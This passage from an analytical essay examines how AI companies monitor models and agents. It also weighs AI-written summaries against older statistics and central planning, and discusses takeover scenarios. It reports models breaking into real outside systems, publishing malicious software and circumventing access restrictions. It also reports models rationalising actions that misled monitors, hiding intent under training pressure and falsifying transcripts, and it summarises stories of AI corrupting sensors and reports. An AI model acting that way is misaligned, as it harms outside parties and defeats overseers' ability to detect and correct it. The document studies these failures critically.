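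Grouping the summaries by user avoids one of the losses that staged summaries can cause. In the gas leak example, ten reports vanished because they were randomly split across different batches. With grouping, a click farm's clicks will mostly land in the same batch. The citations also let reviewers trace findings back to the records, which most dashboards don't allow. The instruction to look beyond the definitions has proved useful, since the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its definitions did not specifically cover.

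To test the first step, Anthropic staff compared summaries with the original interactions, some from real users and some from colleagues simulating misuse. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether the user was doing harm. A summary could pass with minor errors. This standard is easier to meet than keeping every detail of a customer's phone call, but it is the right one if the summary only has to support one decision.

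At those rates, if a user has 300 interactions, about 12 summaries will be too inaccurate and 6 will lack something important. These errors will hardly affect a report on a click farm, because hundreds of other summaries describe the same behaviour. But if the user did something dangerous only once, there is about a 2 percent chance that the first summary leaves out something critical about it. That chance would be higher if dangerous interactions were harder to summarise than ordinary ones.

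Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second-level reports are harder to check. Each report contains inferences about a pattern, so no single passage can confirm or refute it. Reviewers read the report first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and they found the reports highly reliable. But if a report had wrongly made a harmful user look harmless, reviewers would have had no reason to read further. The procedure therefore tests *precision* (the share of flagged users who broke the rules) better than *recall* (the share of rule-breakers who were flagged).

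By early 2025, the worst behaviour Anthropic's monitoring method had found, apart from people testing the system, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic presented the method as early research.

Another Anthropic system, Clio, also summarises conversations, but it then groups similar ones from many users. Anthropic uses it to see broad patterns of use, so it might show that requests for help with marketplace listings had doubled in a month. Hierarchical summarisation, which only Anthropic's safeguards team uses, might show that one account was posting spam.

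### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

An AI company also has to monitor the agents its own staff use. These can be especially sensitive because some can access internal systems and even the code for the company's safeguards. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. People see only the sessions flagged by a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, the model reads the whole transcript, including the agent's written reasoning, and assigns a category and severity level.

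In five months the system had read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. Less than 0.1 percent of traffic went unmonitored.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, one session in 20,000 produced a moderate alert, and up to 20,000 sessions went unread. At the same rate, the unread sessions would contain just one such case, but that estimate is unreliable because they came mainly from custom or local set-ups, where agents may behave differently.

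In one case, the monitoring flagged an agent that had been refused access and tried to get around the restriction. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

OpenAI claimed that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, and others besides. That is reassuring about misbehaviour that people notice, but it doesn't show how much the monitor misses of the kinds they don't. Suppose agents misbehave in 200 sessions, 100 of them obvious and 100 subtle, and the monitor catches every obvious case and no subtle ones. If staff report 20 of the obvious cases, the monitor will have flagged all 20 and 80 more, but missed half of the misbehaviour.

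Critics made a similar point when OpenAI published the claim. They said that employee reports were a low standard and that the company should test the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system replied that an agent would first have to devise such an attack, and that a monitor should detect the planning because current models seemed unable to control their written reasoning. The researcher agreed that testing the monitor against such attacks was a high priority.

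Others asked why anyone should trust OpenAI's latest model to report on itself. The researcher accepted that monitors and agents might collude and that OpenAI needed to measure this. But the researcher thought it made sense to use the most capable models for now, since most misbehaviour came from agents pushing too hard to finish a task. Several monitors, including older models, also reviewed each session. An extra monitor helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the others', and models from the same company may well share some.

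OpenAI conceded that it could not yet say with confidence how much real misbehaviour the monitor missed. The monitor caught every case in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage changes to code, but the company noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects. The absence of top-level alerts is therefore encouraging but hard to interpret because, as in the Ohio control room, its meaning depends on how reliable the alarm is.

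### When each step is acceptable and the whole is not

Many safeguards judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that this approach had stopped working for a model that could pursue a task for days. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI had to suspend internal use of the model.

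An AI agent that is allowed to send emails and asked to arrange a meeting might send a colleague 300 polite reminders overnight. A monitor that sees only one email at a time would pass them all, because each is acceptable on its own and the problem is how many were sent.

Making the monitor of single actions stricter doesn't solve this, because false alarms accumulate. If it wrongly stops one harmless action in a thousand, the probability that it interrupts a harmless session of 2,000 actions at least once is:

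1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

OpenAI's new monitor checks an agent's whole session as it develops. When it finds signs that the agent is crossing a boundary, it can pause the work and ask the user to review it. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

To test its new safeguards, OpenAI re-ran a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test was limited because the model did not always misbehave in the same way the second time, and OpenAI knew what kinds of failure to expect. OpenAI restored limited access and reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

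OpenAI published that reassurance on 20 July 2026. The same day, its security staff traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to agents in OpenAI's own evaluations. The break-in doesn't contradict the reassurance, because the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running on those evaluations. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The March figure of less than 0.1 percent referred only to coding agents, so a reader who took it to cover everything OpenAI's models did would have been misled.

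OpenAI later calculated that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The actual alert came more than a week later than that, and three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion. The estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have performed, since by August OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques using hindsight from its investigation. The delay also had a human cause. One OpenAI team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance.

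OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in every evaluation and training run where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What Anthropic's scans found and missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. By the next day it had found three break-ins, which it made public in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models had been doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment had left the connection open.

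A fourth case came to light in August. The table lists all four.

| Model | What it did | When Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that it took for the fictional target | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | July |
| An internal research model | Broke into a real company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real | July |
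| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside party's system after trying and failing to abandon an impossible task | August |

Nobody noticed these break-ins when they happened. The earliest of the first three happened in April. The fourth happened in January, about seven months before Anthropic discovered it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything either.

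The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company relied on AI agents to do the searching. In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic explained that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the fourth break-in. The original figure was therefore an undercount. Staff found the missing transcripts only because they were assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

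Anthropic then ran a much broader search of about 481 million transcripts, in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those in the second stage and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Only AI could have done this second stage. A person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 770,000 hours, or roughly 400 years of full-time work. The wider search also no longer depended on someone's list of evaluations that might have been connected.

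Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check. If Claude had only a 70 percent chance of catching each such case, independently of the others, it would still find all four about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). The first stage also limits the result to behaviour that leaves traces of internet access.

The three incidents that the scans found in July involved only six of 141,006 runs. That low rate is no guide to how often Mythos 5 would go too far when given both a hard task and an open internet connection, because the runs came from a mixture of models and exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested it with internet access deliberately switched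 on.

### Taking the model's word for it

On 30 July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' own conduct. It said the models had been told there was no internet, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation, conceding that it had been too confident because it had relied only on "what Claude said it believed".

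The first account was based on the reasoning that the models wrote down as they worked, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it had good grounds for thinking so, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each response that the original had received from the systems it was using, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79 percent of the responses to come from real systems. The original model had clearly reached that conclusion only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions.

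A second experiment tested whether the stated belief caused the behaviour. Researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software, edited the evidence it had, and let it continue many times.

| Evidence added | Model says the target may be real | Model goes outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 11% | about 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | almost never | about 45% |
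| Signs of a real system | 88% | about 45% |

The model did not hold back more often after it wrote that the target might be real, as it should have if it had gone ahead only because it thought nothing was real. It abandoned this way of publishing the software only when the researchers added a line stating outright that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 percent of trials.

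Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The experiments support this fairly well, but they ran for only a few turns, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic found no sign that the model was aware of misleading anyone, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. There was also an operational failure, and the company still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the contractor's environment had been sealed.

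Another reassuring point Anthropic made in the July account was that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped without being told to once it recognised a real target. But when researchers re-ran the session from that moment, the model backed away only about 5 percent of the time. The original transcript was accurate, but it recorded an unusually good outcome.

Anthropic had published within a week of finding the incidents, and it blamed the mistake on its wish to disclose them quickly. Publishing quickly was probably right for the organisations affected, which needed to know about the break-ins much more than they needed an explanation of the model's motives. But the company could have reported the actions shown in the logs and left open what the model believed.

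### Which monitors would have caught the break-ins?

Anthropic replayed the first three incidents through several of its monitors. The table shows the share of the model's actions that each monitor would have blocked or flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking | over 40% | over 40% | over 40% |
| Classifier that blocks risky actions by coding agents | 66% | 55% | 7% |
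| Offline monitor, shown the model's reasoning | about 1% | about 50% | some |
| Offline monitor, not shown the reasoning | about 50% | not reported | none |

The *offline monitor*, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the worst of the three incidents. It accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated and treated the activity as permitted, the same mistake as in the company's July report. The OpenAI researcher had expected monitors to catch an agent that planned to deceive them, but as far as Anthropic could tell, Mythos 5 had no such plan. The reasoning it used to justify its actions to itself also misled the monitor.

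Without access to the reasoning, the monitor would have caught Mythos 5 but missed the internal research model, which it detected only because the model remarked on the harm it had done. A sensible approach is to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. On Anthropic's figures, this would have caught all three incidents but produced more false alarms.

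The classifiers that block hacking did best, but they would not have helped here. They flag any offensive hacking, so they would have stopped the exercises almost at the start, and Anthropic had switched them off for that reason. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, designed to detect attempts to leave a test environment, catch them reliably. It built these monitors after the incidents, so the replay shows that they can detect a known problem, but new kinds may be harder to detect.

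AI monitoring can't catch problems in runs it doesn't cover. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The company had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reviews 5 percent of its transcripts at random, it has a 5 percent chance of reading the one run in which a model published malicious software. With four bad runs, as in the Opus 4.7 incident, the chance of reading at least one is only 19 percent.

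People also overruled monitors that were right. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was checking the tasks it trains its models on for ones that rewarded cheating or that no model could solve honestly. Automated monitors flagged some faulty tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic had been producing new tasks faster than its system could vet them. It froze changes for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use, and restored the flagged tasks only after repairs.

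OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when the company penalised models in training for bad intentions in their reasoning, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and it deprives overseers of one of the few records of why a model acted as it did. Anthropic says it adapted its live monitor for training to avoid teaching models to evade it. It also tries to keep the reasoning itself out of training, but discovered in 2026 that some runs had accidentally included it.

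### Who checks the company?

Almost everything known about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic. The company did publish the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its reading of the worst case. It also signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets staff share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks from early September and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

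Even independent investigators need AI to read this much material. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report on the Hugging Face break-in, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 transcripts to "often-unreliable AI agents". They also report that roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation.

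Two other METR reviews of Anthropic show how much a review depends on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigators saw far more. They were free to share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

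## Can AI carry the knowledge that older statistics left out?

METR could at least describe in words the kind of evidence it had to leave out, which isn't possible with a figure on a dashboard. Overseers of large systems have mostly relied on figures because they never had enough people to read anything longer. Language models can do much of that reading, and optimists argue that they could give central overseers the kind of local knowledge that tables never contained.

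### Descriptions instead of numbers

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz distinguished *thin description*, which records what people do, from *thick description*, which explains what it means to them. Trobriand Islanders used to cross dangerous water in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A trade table would show an exchange of useless goods. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski studied the custom and found that the objects symbolised achievement and social standing.

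*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions settled for thin description because only trained people could write and interpret thick description. A health service may define health as well-being, but it ends up judging its hospitals by length of stay and readmissions. Language models could do some of the interpreting and make thick description practical at scale.

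Their most concrete proposal is to automate *qualitative coding*, a standard method in social science. A researcher defines a feature of a text in detail, such as how people's punctuation changes when they are enraged, and assistants score each text from 0 (absent) to 3 (strongly present). Every study needs its own definitions, which take expertise to write. A model would write definitions to suit the case and apply them to every text, and professional coders would score a sample to check the model's scores.

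AI's main advantage over older statistics is probably that it can summarise records after a manager knows what decision the summary is for. Suppose a hospital network gets 10,000 letters of complaint a year. A clerk who files them under five headings as they arrive limits what anyone can later learn from the totals. If the network keeps the letters and a model can reread them all in an afternoon, a manager can ask about cold food in March and, after a death in June, ask whether staff had left weak patients without help at meals. Each answer still leaves out most of what the letters contain.

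Kommers and colleagues argue for a position but don't report an experiment. Scores from 0 to 3 are also still numbers, so a manager who sees only an average score for "dignity at mealtimes" is again relying on an indicator, this time one that a model defined. They warn that a system meant to escape standardisation could simply make it "harder to discern", and that a state able to interpret personal data on this scale could use that ability to police what people think.

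### Substance instead of procedure

Courts and legislatures have a similar problem with expert agencies. As American agencies took on more technical work, from railway rates to air pollution, judges and members of Congress became less able to tell whether a decision was right. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that they fell back on procedure, checking whether the agency had kept a record, given reasons and answered objections. During the Supreme Court's deliberations over an emissions case in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

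The procedures then accumulated. The Environmental Protection Agency recently needed three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. It processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble.

Caputo calls the missing quality *scrutability*, meaning how well outsiders can understand the government. It is roughly the reverse of Scott's legibility. AI could improve scrutability by making complicated decisions easier to understand. Congressional staff might use it to search the entire record of a new rule and find, for instance, which assumptions the rule's cost estimate depends on.

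An invented case shows what they could gain. Suppose a rule costs $4 billion today and will prevent $8 billion of harm in twenty years' time. At a yearly discount rate *r*, which measures how much less a future benefit counts than a present one, that benefit is worth:

8 / (1 + *r*)²⁰ billion dollars

This comes to $5.4 billion at a rate of 2 percent, which makes the rule worth having, but only $2.1 billion at 7 percent, which doesn't. The agency could follow every procedure perfectly in either case. A legislator who learns that the answer changes at 3.5 percent can argue about whether the rate should be above or below that.

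Caputo expects AI to help most with routine decisions on individual claims, such as those for disability benefits. When thousands of officials decide these claims, a court changes little by correcting one of them, but correcting a shared AI system changes every later case. With technical rules, AI can make expert judgement easier to check but can't settle scientific uncertainty. Caputo would keep it from deciding between values such as privacy and security, because its output could make a political choice look like a technical result.

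An agency that uses its own chatbot to explain its proposals could also stress the benefits and play down the costs without saying anything false. Caputo suggests that independent reviewers check a sample of the chatbot's answers.

The proposal depends on the cost of an audit growing more slowly than the complexity of the system being audited. If each doubling of complexity raised the cost by half, auditing a system 32 times as complex would cost about 7.6 times as much. If the cost doubled each time, it would be 32 times as much, and the audits would become another layer of paperwork. Caputo acknowledges that the proposal would fail in the second case, but has no measurements yet.

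### An old argument about planning

In the *socialist calculation debate*, economists have argued for a century about how much a well-informed centre could run. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* that a fully socialist state could not allocate resources rationally. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a concrete one could count the tonnes and working hours each required, but would have no common unit for comparing the two bridges.

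The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself and correct them by trial and error. If builders order 120 tonnes of steel at the official price and the mills supply only 100, the board raises the price. If steel piles up unsold, the board lowers it. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) summarises Hayek's answer as a shift from solving a known problem to discovering scattered knowledge. When Lange returned to the subject in the 1960s, he thought computers had removed the difficulty, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

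That dealt with the arithmetic but not with the source of the figures in the equations. A later paper, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, starts from a list of the outputs planners want and explicitly sets aside how they arrive at that list.

People who build AI disagree about this too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the industry was building "a brain for the world". A year later another AI company, Thinking Machines, cited Hayek to argue the opposite. It described productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and said that pooling it for a central intelligence runs into the same difficulty as central planning (statement quoted by DBx, 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

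### What happens when headquarters can copy local knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turned Hayek's argument into a model and asked what AI would change. In the model, a headquarters and two local managers run a business, such as a chain of cafés. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

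In half of those orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she could produce alone. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last, and that part of her reward is the same no matter who owns the cafés.

Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort when she and headquarters run just her café. Let α be the fraction of *v* that she could achieve alone if she owned it, and let λ be the factor by which her effort gains value when headquarters directs both cafés together. The part of her reward that depends on ownership is then:

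λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns the cafés

*v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the managers own them

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Owning the cafés never reduces headquarters' incentive to make an effort, so this condition is enough for central ownership to produce more. If a manager could achieve a fifth of the value alone, the condition holds when joint direction makes her effort more than 60 percent more valuable.

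The result changes if each café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, which she can't pass on. When headquarters works with only one manager, the other café is useless to them, so the gain from running both disappears. Under central ownership, a manager's reward falls from λ*v*/6 to *v*/6, which is always less than she would get as an owner. Headquarters now has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés. The managers should therefore own the cafés however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion that control belongs with the person who has the knowledge.

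If AI can copy what the manager knows, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Central control then becomes possible, but it is worthwhile only where coordination matters enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add a limit on attention. If headquarters can process only *K* of its *N* cafés, the condition becomes:

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

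For a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.2, this gives:

| Cafés that headquarters can process | λ must be more than |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

AI that raises *K* from 10 to 100 would cut the required gain from twelvefold to 20 percent.

Their evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s a central computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The combined market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. The two company histories are good evidence that information technology can take decisions away from local managers. The market shares are weaker evidence, because a large company may still give its local managers plenty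 of freedom.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge could also move the other way. Much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, such as how to market food or manage suppliers, is at headquarters, while a manual already covers many local decisions. A restaurant owner with an AI system that forecasts demand might no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect central control to win where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other. The direction of the shift depends largely on whose knowledge becomes easier to copy, which the model can't predict.

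### Which obstacles does AI remove?

Central planners have lacked computing power, knowledge that nobody had written down, and people with good reasons to report honestly. AI and faster hardware have helped most with computing power. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) argues that no known method could solve a realistic planning problem exactly before the data went out of date. But real markets don't find exact solutions either, and a planner would welcome an answer close to the best one.

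The same paper uses an older theorem in favour of prices. In a simple economy without pollution or economies of scale, prices lead to an efficient result while requiring people to exchange as few numbers as possible. That was a powerful argument when clerks had to read every message, but it is weaker when a machine can read a million pages.

AI can carry some unwritten knowledge, but not all of it. People left much of this knowledge unwritten only because writing took too long. A nurse can now describe a problem aloud and let software transcribe it. AI can also learn skills that experts can't explain, using recordings of their work.

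Some knowledge, however, doesn't exist until somebody acts. A family may not know how much extra rent it would pay for a shorter commute until it has to give up something else to pay it. *Crisis without Collapse* treats such knowledge as unavailable before the choice, even to the person making it. Acemoglu (2023) likewise stresses that Hayek cared as much about creating information as about using it. A model trained on past choices may predict the next ones well, but it would have less and less to learn from if a plan replaced people's choices.

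Copying knowledge could also reduce its supply. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the chain still can't profit from the manager's effort without her. If AI could run the café without her, she would lose her share and her reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that centralisation may discourage people from investing in skills. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a related problem, in which AI lets senior staff manage with fewer beginners, so fewer beginners get the chance to learn from them. In that model, firms automate more early-career work than is good for society.

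AI helps least with the problem of incentives. In the café model nobody lies, so headquarters receives knowledge intact once it can be passed on. A real manager who expected to lose her bargaining power would have a reason to keep her best methods off the record, as Soviet directors hid spare capacity. Even Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who support computer planning, wrote in 1993 that planners need "the right measures and incentives" as well as the right hardware and software, as quoted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*.

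AI can help where it lets the centre collect information without relying on the people who report to it, as China's automatic air monitors did at first. But what the centre wants still matters, as it did with Mao. The Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s killed five million people. Acemoglu points out that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine did not come from a failure of calculation.

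### New categories, new blind spots

Some researchers doubt that AI differs in kind from the older tools. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues, compares the models to markets, bureaucracies and libraries, which also reorganise information that people have produced. Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi develop the comparison in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a language model simplifies reality just as official records do, even if no official chose the categories it finds.

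Simplifications can favour one side. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Suppose the top grade began at a quality score of 60. The owner of a grain store could buy two loads scoring 50 and one scoring 80, mix them to an average of 60, and sell all three at the top price. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how such a technical-looking scheme cheated them. They could at least read the grades, but even an AI model's developers can't fully describe its internal categories, so citizens may find it harder still to object to them.

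Farrell and Shalizi also argue that training a model to do well on average makes it worse at handling unusual cases, and that it may not flag them. They cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who says that AI is good at grouping the common themes in public comments but poor at spotting the rare comment that contains information new to officials. If ministers judge officials by AI-written reports, Farrell and Shalizi expect those officials to write for AI readers, as listed companies already do.

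They still concede that language models can go "a remarkable way" towards connecting what a large organisation knows, such as paper files in a Nebraska field office and statistics collected in Florida. They call the result a "cockeyed synopticon", an overview of everything, but with its own distortions.

Both a model's summary and a clerk's table lose information. The argument about unusual cases is a more serious objection to using models, but it rests on how models are trained and how they perform on average. It doesn't show that a model would fail if told to look for reports that fit no category.

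### What evidence would decide it?

Computer experiments have not yet tested Hayek's main point. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* compares different ways of allocating resources, but acknowledges that it does not yet test them on the same discovery problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose checking whether companies that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers. This would show whether control moves, but not whether decisions improve.

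A more direct test would randomly select half of a ministry's regions and let their overseers use AI to consult the full text of local reports, while overseers of the other regions kept the usual indicators. Researchers could then compare both groups' decisions with what inspectors later found. Optimists should expect fewer mistakes in the first group, especially on matters that no indicator covers. Sceptics should expect little improvement on rare or new problems, and a benefit that shrinks as local staff learn how the centre uses their reports. The test would have to run for several years to detect that decline.

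On present evidence, the optimists are most convincing about existing text whose writers had little reason to slant it, such as old complaint letters, provided somebody can check the originals. The sceptics are most convincing when a problem is new or when the writers' careers depend on how the centre reads them. They are also more convincing than the optimists about knowledge that people acquire only by choosing. *Crisis without Collapse* says its position on this point would be wrong if someone discovered a reliable way to learn what people want without making them give anything up for it.

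## Could a misleading overview contribute to a catastrophe?

Inflated harvest reports probably helped to cause the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Most other monitoring failures have done less damage, and somebody eventually put them right. Some researchers fear that AI could contribute to a failure that nobody can correct afterwards. Their accounts differ, but together they suggest an argument with five steps:

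1. Overseers come to depend on summaries that AI makes.
2. People and AI systems get steadily better at producing whatever those summaries count as success.
3. Independent ways of finding out what is happening decay.
4. Institutions rely on similar AI models, so they make the same errors at the same time.
5. By the time anyone notices the harm, nobody can reverse it.

There is good evidence that overseers have begun to depend on AI and that effort shifts towards whatever they measure. There is strong evidence that AI models share errors, but much less evidence that institutions share errors as a result. Little evidence supports the claim that independent knowledge decays, and the claim about irreversible harm is mostly conjecture.

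Small doubts add up in an argument like this. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five a chance of 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent. At 50 percent per step, the figure is 3 percent. (Shared errors aren't strictly necessary, since one army or government could do enough damage alone.)

### Stories in which the reports stay good

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He first distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether he decided well. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, which widens the gap between the two kinds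 of goal. A police force that used it to reduce reported crime might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

At first, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Christiano expects this work to become too complicated for people, who will hand it to AI systems that also pursue measurable goals. Many people will still be getting richer, and experts will disagree about whether anything is wrong. There may never be a moment when everyone recognises the problem.

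The second half of the essay describes a more abrupt danger, in which training produces AI systems that seek influence. While such a system was weak, it would behave helpfully, because that would be the best way to gain more responsibility, so favouring systems that seem helpful would not remove it. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of these systems might stop cooperating at the same time. Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce them.

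His later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) says more about monitoring. In the story, AI runs factories, investments and defence, and people judge it by results because they can no longer follow how it works. One factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones corrupt the signals so that a city appears safe when they have let the enemy take it. People discover and fix both problems. They penalise systems whose results later turn out to be false, compare signals with satellite images, install more cameras and audit the auditors.

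These corrections train the AI systems to avoid reports of trouble, so they avoid trouble itself only when people would find out about it. Once machines also build the sensors and communication lines, seizing the sensors becomes another way to guarantee good reports. When people in the story take a factory apart to investigate, they find machinery they can't understand. Some AI auditors report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report one but can't explain it. In the end, the machines disable the sensors, replace the data with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

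The overseers in this story look past the display but can't interpret what they find, so critics can't object that they never look. The story does rely on other strong assumptions. Christiano deliberately made the technical problem harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expects, putting the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each. The story also requires that no AI auditor can demonstrate a real danger in terms people understand, even though such an auditor would be extremely valuable.

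### Losing influence while the figures improve

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to catastrophe that needs no coordinated deception. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want, much as governments funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens. Competition would still push companies and states to hand more decisions to AI.

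Growth in an economy's headline output could hide a fall in wages. If output triples from 100 to 300 while the share that goes to wages falls from 60 to 10 percent, total wages halve, from 60 to 30. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar pattern in government. Crime might fall and services improve while citizens lose their ability to understand or influence decisions, and any review of those decisions might depend on more AI.

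They also doubt that the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes.

Accurate reporting would not be enough to prevent this. National accounts already record wages as well as output, so a government could see the problem and still lack the power or the will to act. A misleading overview would make matters worse because voters and officials would take longer to realise what they were losing, but it is only one part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

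### Do other ways of knowing decay?

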